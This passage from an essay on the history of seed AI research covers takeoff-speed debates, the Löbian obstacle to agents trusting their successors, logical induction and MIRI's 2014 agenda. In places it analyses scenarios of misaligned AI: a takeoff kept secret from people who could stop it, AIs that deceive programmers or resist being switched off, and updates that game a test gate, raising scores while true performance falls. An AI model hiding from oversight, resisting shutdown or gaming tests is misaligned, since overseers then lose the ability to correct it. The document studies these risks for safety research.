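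His own view was the "intelligence explosion", in which *k* is well above 1 and each round is quick. Fermi's pile also had slow rounds, because about 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. The reaction needed these to keep growing, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the other neutrons alone had given the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

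Improvements that require a new chip factory would slow an AI's self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. The intelligence explosion Yudkowsky describes relies on improvements that need no new factory, such as writing better software and buying or stealing existing computers.

Computing power could be a bottleneck, because AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take computer time. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. A smarter AI might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to do more than a human with less data and less computation, but he had no measurement of how much less. If experiments are slow, even excellent returns on thinking could produce something closer to his combustion case.

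His main evidence against a fizzle came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the previous step. He concluded that returns did not diminish sharply up to the human level.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because selection on the brain may have become stronger over the last few million years, as Yudkowsky himself suggested in 2008. If so, later improvements could have been harder to produce than earlier ones, even if they took the same amount of time.

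Chess is just as hard to interpret. A given program's rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. But at any level of play, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the available points, so a gain that looks modest in rating can be large in results. Whether returns diminish depends partly on the unit, and general intelligence had no agreed unit. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curves of returns precisely enough that historical evidence could refute some of them.

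### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question in a compact form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that also uses the term "seed AI":

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If programmers supply 10 units of effort a year and each step takes 5, the system gains two steps a year. Once the AI does most of the work itself, optimisation power also grows, because a smarter AI supplies more effort.

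To see what this does, let intelligence *I* start at 1, and let the AI supply *I* units of effort a year. Recalcitrance also starts at 1. The result then depends on how the difficulty changes:

| Recalcitrance as *I* rises | *I* after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (1/*I*) | Grows without limit | – | – |
| Stays constant | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| Rises with the square root of *I* | 2.25 | 6.25 | 36 |
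| Rises in proportion to *I* | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Rises with the square of *I* | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

If the difficulty of improving the AI stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises as fast as intelligence, the two cancel out and the AI improves at a steady rate.

These figures are a problem for one of Yudkowsky's favourite arguments from 2008, that a self-improving AI should either "flatline or blow up" because only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. The last three rows all show intermediate outcomes, as does every case between those rows, so the range of laws that avoid both extremes, which he called a keyhole, is a good deal wider than he claimed.

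He had a better argument about speed. The unit of time in the table need not be a year. A two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, and he saw no reason why a process running on such machines should be limited to human timescales. If the unit were an hour, even the AI whose difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence would reach 169 within a week. Whether the unit can be that short depends on how long the AI must wait for experiments and new hardware.

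Fast growth also helps a leader stay in front. Suppose two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, one of them six months behind. If both double every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If they double every week, it is about 67 million times as capable, so a six-month lead, which is ordinary in most industries, might be decisive. Hanson's case therefore depends on information leaking faster as growth speeds up.

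Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". That is true of projects in general, but one that needs a large share of the world's computers would be hard to hide.

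He also wrote that it would count against his analysis if programmers took an AI that mostly didn't modify itself and pushed it to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and its intelligence kept rising smoothly.

Measuring recalcitrance is harder than measuring progress. Rapidly falling costs, as with computer chips, can suggest that improvement is getting easier. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that costs tend to fall as an industry's total production rises, so the progress may come from growing effort. It cites a comparison of industries in which production doubled in less time than costs took to halve. Likewise, if AI research progresses twice as fast while the effort behind it quadruples, recalcitrance has doubled, although a graph of the progress alone would show an acceleration.

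### A community of scientists and a list of limits

A year before the debate, J. Storrs Hall had asked whether a program could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers called this idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt, including Eurisko, had eventually stopped improving. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) thought they had generalised too far. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, and individual people get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole keeps learning because when one scientist clings to a bad idea, others try different ones. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than people feared.

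He had practical reasons too. He estimated that in 2007 only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI. He expected early versions of the software to be incomplete and full of bugs, and predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

Hall was responding to Vinge and Bostrom, but Yudkowsky's arguments about speed and copying also apply to him. A community of human scientists takes decades to train, whereas a community of AIs could be copies of one program. Hall himself expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run it 1,000 times faster, fast enough to do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. If so, needing a community would delay a takeoff only while hardware is scarce. His prediction about programmers also now looks wrong, since programming was among the first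 skilled jobs that AI systems did well. Yudkowsky had expected something like this in LOGI.

Hall later argued, as Yampolskiy reports, that a young AI would do better to sell its labour and buy improvements than to make its own, because it could not compete with a company such as Intel. Yudkowsky could accept this, because he counted buying computers as reinvestment. But Intel would sell the same chips to the AI's competitors, so an AI that bought its improvements would have a hard time outrunning them.

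Yampolskiy's survey gathers many possible limits on self-improving software, of widely varying strength. Physics sets a ceiling on computation, but he thought current systems were probably very far below it. Some problems, such as checkers, have already been solved perfectly, so there is no room for improvement, and others have no solution that any intelligence could find. All of these limits apply to every project, so they restrict how capable AIs can become but don't settle whether one AI will reach those limits before the others.

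His more practical worries concern the process itself:

- An AI has to test whether its new version is smarter, and nobody knows how to test intelligence well above the tester's own. A new version may also be better at chess and worse at poker.
- Small bugs that do no harm at first may pile up over many versions until they ruin the system.
- Understanding a mind may take more intelligence than that mind has. A squirrel cannot work out how a squirrel's brain operates, and an AI might lose its grasp of itself as it becomes more complicated. Yampolskiy called this the "Munchausen obstacle".

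Yudkowsky's plan in LOGI to start with small components partly avoids the last difficulty, but piecemeal changes would not be enough once the AI is supposed to redesign itself. Testing seems the most serious problem, because an AI that can't tell good changes from bad ones will either stall or drift, no matter how many changes it can think of.

Some of the formal arguments are much weaker. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program, roughly the length of its shortest description, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rewrites. This is because anyone can describe the millionth version by giving the first version and an instruction to run the process a million times, and writing "a million" takes only about 20 bits. Yudkowsky correctly objected that a program doesn't need a longer shortest description to invent powerful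 technology, so the limit has little bearing on what the program can achieve.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't. The same argument would show that nobody can learn French, because it treats being able to learn something as already being able to do it. Yampolskiy treats the question as open, and no self-improving software of the strong kind existed when he wrote.

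### Whether anyone should try

Even if one system could outrun everyone else, it would not follow that anybody should build it. Hanson warned Yudkowsky that most people who took such a plan seriously would regard it as "an act of war", however kind the AI's values were supposed to be. He also worried that talk of a race would start one. A group that believes its rivals want total victory will hurry and refuse to share, which gives its rivals reason to do the same.

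Yudkowsky answered that he didn't intend to give an AI his own opinions. Under his 2004 proposal, it would work out what humanity as a whole would want after much more thought, and act where those wishes agreed. He compared this to dividing a pie into equal shares instead of grabbing all of it. Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's choice, and that many people would not be grateful for it. The objection is strong, because people can accept that the shares are equal and still resent that nobody asked them who should cut the pie. But it doesn't protect anyone from a less scrupulous project, and Yudkowsky thought one would come first by default.

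Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, went further and rejected any AI that decides humanity's fate, even a perfectly safe one, because people want to determine their own lives. He thought it equally wrong to lock an AI into values that others had chosen. He proposed instead that people and AI improve together, so that no one would be superintelligent compared with anyone else. Before each round of self-improvement, the AI would have to use brain technology to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach, and test that the two were equal.

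Cortese admitted that software is much easier to change than a brain, and that changing a brain too quickly might break the continuity of the person. The AI would therefore have to spend most of its time waiting for people to catch up, and any project that didn't wait could overtake it. His two moral demands also conflict, because an AI that is free to revise its values may decide to stop waiting. Preventing this would require a guarantee that one goal survives every rewrite, which Cortese had hoped his scheme would make unnecessary.

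## 2013 to 2016: Why an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting its successor

Since 2005, Yudkowsky had wanted the kind of guarantee that Cortese hoped to do without. By 2013 he and his colleagues at MIRI had found that the most obvious way to get it fails because of a theorem logicians had known since 1955. An agent that acts only on proofs generally can't approve a successor that acts on the same kind of proofs, even if the successor has the same goal and is just as careful.

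Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked at Google, set out the problem in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). Yudkowsky says in his announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that they refined it at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013. An agent "tiles" if it would approve of building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations like tiles across a floor. A seed AI must at least tile in this sense if it is to keep its goals through thousands of rewrites.

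### An agent that acts on proofs

A formal theory is a list of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. A theory T "proves" a statement φ if some finite series of steps leads from T's axioms to φ. A simple program can check each step.

Proofs are strings of symbols, which we can encode as numbers. So a theory T about numbers can also express statements about proofs, including its own. The usual notation for "T proves φ" is □φ.

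Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir, and its goal, G, is that the reservoir never overflows. Its theory T includes axioms about water, gates and computers, and it takes an action only if T proves "if I take this action, then G". This rule resembles the Gödel machine's, except that the agent needs a proof only that the action achieves G, not that it is better than waiting.

The agent considers handing the gates to a successor that can find much longer proofs. The successor has the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. As with Yudkowsky's stronger chess player, the first agent can't list in advance what the successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper on Vingean reflection by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. It follows that the first agent has to reason about its successor in general terms. It might do so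 like this:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes leads to G.

The agent can get the first line by reading the successor's code, and it needs the third to approve the successor. The second line requires a proof that all of T's theorems are true, including the ones the agent hasn't seen, and T can't prove that. The agent has relied on T for every decision it ever made, but it never needed this proof before because it used one theorem at a time and had proved each one.

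### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a theory T contains enough arithmetic, as Peano arithmetic (PA) does, and T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" (written □φ → φ), then T already proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. If T could prove that all its theorems are true, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. So no consistent theory of this kind can supply the second line of the agent's argument. An inconsistent theory can, but its approval is worthless because it proves every statement.

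The proof of the theorem is short. It needs three facts about provability:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can verify the steps of a proof.
2. T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ, because anyone holding both proofs can join them.
3. T proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is the first fact again, now proved inside T.

It also needs Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. Let λ be the sentence "if T proves λ, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, as in the theorem. The following argument then works in T.

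Suppose T proves λ. By the third fact, T proves that it proves λ. Since λ is the statement that if T proves λ, then φ, T also proves φ. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that □λ implies □φ. By assumption, T proves that □φ implies φ, so it also proves that □λ implies φ. That last statement is λ, so T proves λ. By the first fact, T also proves □λ, and therefore φ.

The same argument works for any statement φ. φ could be the claim that the reservoir won't overflow, or that the moon is made of cheese. The conclusion follows from the assumption that T proves that whatever T proves is true.

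The agent already requires a proof that each rewrite is safe, which people sometimes suggest as a solution. This rule excludes more than a few safe rewrites that the agent can't prove safe. It excludes even a successor that is identical to the agent in every respect that matters for safety. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

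The mathematician Nik Weaver replied to the tiling paper in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He distinguished between accepting another agent's judgement about one action and accepting every judgement it might make. If the successor only makes suggestions, the first agent can ask for the proof behind each one and check it, so it never needs to assume that all the successor's judgements are sound. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some parts of its source code stay off limits to modification. Weaver notes that the problem becomes much harder once the successor may act on its own.

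Checking every proof the successor produces is a reasonable safeguard while the old agent can keep up. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding it, but the old agent still becomes a bottleneck if the successor produces a trillion-step proof every second. A seed AI is also supposed to replace its old self, so the old agent would no longer be there to check the proofs.

### A ladder of weaker theories

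The simplest way out is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Start with PA. Let T₁ be PA plus axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't object to this, because no theory vouches for itself. In three generations, it goes like this:

| Generation | Theory it uses | Successors it can approve |
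|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | Those that use T₁ or PA |
| Second | T₁ | Those that use PA |
| Third | PA | None that use PA |

The first agent knows that its successor acts only on what T₁ proves, and T₂ allows it to conclude that these actions lead to G. The second agent can reason the same way about the third. To approve a successor that also relies on PA, the third would need to show that PA's theorems are true, which PA can't do. It might still approve a successor that relies on only part of PA, but that successor could then approve only one that relies on a still weaker theory.

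The programmers can start higher up the chain, for example at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. The AI then gets a million approved rewrites before it reaches PA, which is as many as Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues had asked for in 2010. Writing down a much larger number takes only a few more symbols, so the chain can be longer than any AI is likely to need, and I find it hard to see its running out as a practical emergency.

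An agent on rung 500 still has to turn down a better design that also uses rung 500, even though it can't point to anything wrong with it. If two agents are built separately on the same rung, neither can trust the other's proofs. Each generation also has slightly weaker axioms about which proofs to trust than its parent, although it is supposed to be more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took these problems as a sign that something was missing from the theory of rational agents, and looked for a way to let every generation use the same axioms.

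### The same theory in every generation

One of the solutions in their paper, parametric polymorphism, uses an unspecified whole number κ. The theory includes an axiom that its own proofs can be trusted once κ is lowered by 1. Roughly, if the theory proves something about κ, and κ is above 0, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the goal is to keep the reservoir from overflowing for the next κ hours. The successor acts only if the theory proves that its action prevents an overflow for κ hours. From this, the first agent can conclude only that the reservoir is safe for κ − 1 hours after the handover. If the handover takes an hour and the first agent can prove that this hour is safe too, it has the κ hours it needs. The successor can use the same argument about the next agent. All the agents use the same theory, and because κ has no particular value, it doesn't fall to zero after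 repeated handovers.

The axiom doesn't lead to a contradiction, because one can justify it for one value of κ at a time. It has no content when κ is 0. When κ is 1, it relies only on the case of 0, and so on.

Something like the subtraction is necessary, because too much trust causes a different problem, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, no matter when. Today it can either press the button or build a successor with the same goal for tomorrow. If it trusts its successor completely, it can reason that the successor will act only in ways that get the button pressed, so it doesn't need to press the button now. The successor reasons the same way the next day, and so on. Each agent has an apparently good argument that somebody will press the button, but nobody ever does.

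With κ in the goal, the button has to be pressed within κ days. Each handover uses up a day, and none are left at κ = 0, so passing the job on forever doesn't count as success. An ordinary deadline would have a similar effect. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems in the field, parametric polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, as does a second construction, the "consistency waterfall".

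The overview describes a remaining problem with these constructions, which it calls naturalistic self-trust. Suppose an agent's records show that it proved last week that a certain valve is safe, but it has deleted the proof to save space. The agent knows that T proves the valve safe, but by Löb's theorem it generally can't conclude from this that the valve is safe, so it has to find the proof again. Any engineer would trust the record, allowing for a small chance of error, and none of the constructions fully explains why that is reasonable.

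The solutions so far are also limited to satisficers, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. A satisficer accepts any action that meets its goal, such as keeping a reservoir from overflowing, whereas a maximiser looks for the best action. Most of the AIs Yudkowsky worries about are maximisers.

### What it costs to change the logic

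Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, put some of this into working software. They implemented the rule "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. This let them build a model of HOL inside HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in the model, and they showed how to make φ mean the same thing inside the model as outside it.

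The large cardinal is the extra rung in the same ladder. Extending the method to something like the κ trick required an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. The work shows that a computer can carry out the reasoning that mathematicians describe, but an AI that used it would be only as trustworthy as the assumption it relies on.

Weaver's own solution was to replace truth with assertibility. A statement is assertible, roughly, if a rational agent has grounds to affirm it, and his systems can affirm their own soundness in that sense. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes a related approach. Its agents have true knowledge but don't always know whether they know something. This removes the third of the facts about provability used above, which the proof of Löb's theorem needs. The agents' beliefs only have to be consistent and rest on strong evidence.

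Both approaches describe human reasoners better than proof does. But the first agent wants to know that the reservoir won't overflow. If it learns only that its successor will have consistent beliefs and strong evidence about the reservoir, it still needs a way to infer from this that the reservoir won't overflow.

The LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle* gives a more dismissive answer, that the problem comes from looking for trust in the wrong place. It argues that any agent that uses a logic must already believe the logic is sound, or it wouldn't act on its conclusions. This belief lies outside the logic. An agent that holds it can accept a proof from anybody, including its successor, so the obstacle disappears.

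This works for one step. Suppose the agent approves its successor using T plus the outside belief that T is sound. The successor will use the same combination to approve a successor of its own. The first agent then has to trust decisions that rest on the combination, but it only has a belief that T is sound. Adding a belief that the combination is sound produces a stronger combination, which raises the same problem, and so on without end.

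### Probabilities instead of certainty

Perhaps the mistake is to require that the agent be certain about its successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in April 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out probabilistic agents trusting their successors, but Armstrong didn't show that they do.

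Earlier that spring, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had drafted a paper on a closely related problem. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because someone could then write "this sentence is false" in it. They replaced truth with probability and showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes this result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

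The trick is to let the system know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. If it gives φ a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain that this probability lies between *a* and *b*.

The system can give the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 50%" a probability of exactly 50% without contradiction. If it gave the sentence 30%, it would be certain that the probability lies between, say, 29% and 31%. It would then be certain that the sentence is true, and should have given it 100%. If it gave the sentence 70%, it would be certain that the sentence is false, and should have given it 0%. At 50% neither argument works, because the system can't tell whether its probability is exactly 50% or slightly less.

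Yudkowsky recounts in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that Christiano had brought the idea to a week-long workshop. No agent can use the result, because it shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them, which Yudkowsky gives as the main drawback.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method, which a computer could run in principle, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method revises those probabilities day by day as a slow theorem-prover produces results. For example, it comes to assign about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to work out the digit.

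The method treats probabilities as prices. Each statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it's false, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Traders, which are efficient computer programs, look for patterns in the prices that they can exploit. The prices are a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If true statements of some recognisable kind stayed at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them all, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

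If PA is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, and any large enough *n*, a logical inductor based on PA is nearly certain by day *n* that PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. But it never becomes certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction of any length. Garrabrant and colleagues compare its answer to that general question with a human philosopher's. The limited answer may be enough for an agent's practical purposes, because any proof its successor writes will be finite.

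They also proved a form of self-trust. For a reasoner to trust its later self, it isn't enough that its probability today equals the average of what it expects its probability to be later. Suppose a reasoner gives φ 50% today and thinks there are two equally likely possibilities: φ is true and it will come to give φ 0%, or φ is false and it will come to give φ 100%. The average is 50%, but the reasoner expects its later probability to be wrong in both cases.

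They wanted a reasoner to be able to rely on its later self's conclusions without knowing the reasons for them. If it assumes that its later self will give φ a probability of more than 90%, it should now give φ at least about 90%. The reservoir agent lacked a very similar property.

The exact version of the property is false, again because of self-reference. Let φ be the sentence "my later self will give φ less than 50%". If the reasoner assumes that its later self will give φ 50% or more, then φ is false, so on that assumption it should give φ 0%, not 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment of logical induction, explains that the theorem therefore gives today's reasoner only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The theorem replaces a sharp cut-off at 90% with a sliding scale that rises from no weight at 90% to full weight slightly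 above it. The scale can be arbitrarily narrow, as long as its width isn't zero.

I think this is the best result of the period, though it's a long way from a safe seed AI. The result holds only as *n* grows without limit, so a logical inductor could distrust itself for the first trillion days without violating the theorem. The theorem covers a reasoner that runs the same algorithm for longer, but not one that replaces its algorithm with a better one. A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

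### A result about decisions

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues tried to supply the missing decisions. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent's design tiles if each stage of the agent trusts the later stages.

They used updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every possible situation at the start. If only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, it then has no reason to modify itself, because anything it could gain by doing so was already available as a plan. This theorem is easy to prove but nearly useless, because no real agent can plan for everything, and one that could would have no decisions left to trust to its later self.

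Their more interesting theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, knowing the rule by which it will choose later but not what it will choose. Under several assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption, which rules out most of what a seed AI is for, is that a modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and can't trigger further modifications.

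Another assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as if it had worked out the best choice itself. Demski and colleagues compare this with knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle. It also assumes a good part of the conclusion, since an agent that already expects its later choices to be that good has little reason to interfere with them.

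They had hoped to build on logical induction, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. This is a problem for updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the commitments it would have made based on those beliefs. They expect that extra conditions on the early beliefs will lead to theorems that are more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

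### Agents that don't use proofs

Nobody builds AI that decides by proof, which is an objection to most of this work. Fallenstein and Soares agreed that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proof because it was the best formal model of abstract reasoning available, and they hoped the insights would carry over.

The usual alternative, expected utility, was worse for this purpose. An agent using it scores each action by averaging over everything that might follow. To score building a successor, the agent would have to work out what the successor would do in every situation, which it can't do if the successor is smarter. A proof-based agent can separate invention from checking, as chip engineers do, so it only has to understand its successor's checker.

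The Löbian obstacle hasn't carried over to real systems, since it depends on certainty and they have none. Hibbard, whose machines Yudkowsky had criticised with the smiling-faces example, added in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that even proof-based agents must make assumptions about their environment and the reliability of their own memory, so their certainty was always conditional. The underlying difficulty remains, because an agent still has to judge decisions it can't predict. In the theorem of 2025, that difficulty reappears as an assumption about chess moves.

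Recent work on self-improving language models mostly avoids the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal limits on recursive self-improvement, but requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. That seems sensible for one rewrite, but the approximations add up over many rewrites. Proof was attractive in the first place because small risks accumulate in this way.

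Another way to avoid the problem is to keep part of the system fixed. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling agents, one reader asks whether researchers could assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and let everything beneath it become very capable. The programmers would then have to trust the fixed part, but the AI would never need to prove anything about it. Lenat did this with Eurisko, and Brown had wanted something similar in 1998. I suspect most engineers would accept such a design, although it isn't quite a seed AI.

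Keeping a checker fixed doesn't guarantee that it judges updates correctly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of gate developers actually use, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update, such as a set of tests or an automated reviewer. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof builds an update that runs the gate on its own code. The update performs better than the current program if the gate rejects it and no better if the gate accepts it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result also holds for gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to err a third of the time.

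The mathematics here is classical, as Moser and colleagues say. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a gate can avoid accepting bad updates by being too strict, as the Gödel machine is. Löb's theorem is more awkward for a seed AI than this result, because it concerns a successor that is sound and follows the agent's own rule.

Their other result is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. If the gate runs each program for a limited time and there are finitely many proposals, it can find every update that improves the test score. But they constructed a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering true performance. Suppose the test covers a program's first thousand steps, and each update gains one point there and loses two points later. After five updates, the program scores five points higher on the test but is five points worse overall, even though the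 gate correctly found that each update raised the test score.

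## December 2014: What the technical agenda kept and what it left out

On 23 December 2014, MIRI published its research programme, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It collects problems that Soares and Fallenstein thought people should work on before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. One of its six topics is trust between an agent and its successor. The fourteen-page paper never uses the term "seed AI". Its references don't include CFAI or LOGI, and "Friendly AI" occurs only in the title of a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky.

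The agenda uses a new word, "aligned", for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The Institute's definition of "Friendly" had also required the AI to keep pursuing such goals as it changed itself. Soares and Fallenstein's definition leaves out that condition, although the agenda still has a section on the problem of meeting it.

### Six research topics

Soares and Fallenstein begin by asking how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers fix their mistakes. Four of the agenda's six topics belong to the first question.

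The agenda calls for a theory because tests can miss things. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by trial and error, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this, because the simulation would have included only the features that seemed relevant. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a proof about the board would also have missed the radio unless its axioms included radio waves.

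**World models.** In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and favours the simple ones. That predictor sits outside the world it predicts, but a real AI runs on a computer inside the world, and nobody has worked out which explanations such an agent should consider. Another problem is how to apply an AI's goal when its model of the world changes. For example, an AI might have the goal of making diamond, defined as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If it later adopts a quantum model of physics, it has to find the carbon atoms in a model that may contain nothing labelled as carbon.

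**Decision theory.** To choose an action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took actions that it will not in fact take. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate (say, 3 points each) than if both defect (1 point each). If the players are identical copies of one program, they will make the same choice, so cooperating is better. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning treats the other player's choice as fixed, so it defects and gets 1 point instead of 3.

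Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what an agent already knows. An agent can know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because it hasn't had time to work it out. Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the rules also knows all their consequences. MIRI's best answer to this problem was the logical inductors of 2016.

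**Vingean reflection** is the question of how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter one, and it includes the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Existing methods could verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but nobody can list the general's strategies in advance.

The main problem in error tolerance is corrigibility. Another is how to give an AI a reason to have little effect on the world. Even stating this problem precisely is hard, because the AI's memory is physical and so the AI can't avoid affecting the world.

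**Value learning.** An AI may understand what its makers intended without caring about it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. The AI therefore has to learn what people want in a way that makes it want the same things, and the examples it learns from may mislead it. If the examples labeled as good show happy people, it may learn to build simple mechanical figures that look happy, which is the smiling-faces problem. Soares and Fallenstein would like the AI to notice what its examples leave open and ask about it. It should also be able to guess that it matters whether the figures are human, but not whether there is a breeze.

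### The seed AI plan without the name

The idea of seed AI is easiest to see in the section on Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein think that people may build "generally intelligent systems that go on to create or attain superintelligence" rather than design a superintelligence directly. Such a system could build a new one or modify itself, and the outcome would depend on how well it reasons about those changes. The supporting paper on this topic has "Self-Improving Agents" in its title, and its abstract, which MIRI published in January 2015, is explicitly about making the result of an intelligence explosion safe.

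The list of problems only partly supports reading the agenda as a formal version of the seed AI programme. Only two of the fourteen technical problems, Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle, arise only for an agent that builds or becomes something smarter. A highly capable AI whose code could never be changed, even by the AI itself, would still need a model of a world that contains it and a sound way to make decisions. It might also have the wrong goals and resist being switched off.

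But that count understates seed AI's influence on the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein left out work that people could safely hand over to an AI. They give computer vision as an example, because most capable AIs would have their own reasons to get better at it. They had to include corrigibility, because it makes no sense to ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design one that doesn't. They were aiming for a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system" that could do much of the remaining research itself. That goal is very close to the original appeal of a seed AI, and it helped determine which problems they studied, including those unrelated to self-modification. A team that expected to design the final system by hand would have needed a much longer list of problems.

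The agenda exists in two versions, and the later one relies less on self-improvement. MIRI renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, also by Soares and Fallenstein and still dated 2014. In a note of July 2016 added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the organisation said that the new title would help distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. That explains the title, but the text changed as well:

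| | First version | Retitled version |
|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | In the main text, as a reason to choose problems that people can't delegate | In a footnote |
| What might arrive before the theory is ready | Enough practical understanding to "spark an intelligence explosion" | "Generally intelligent AI systems" |
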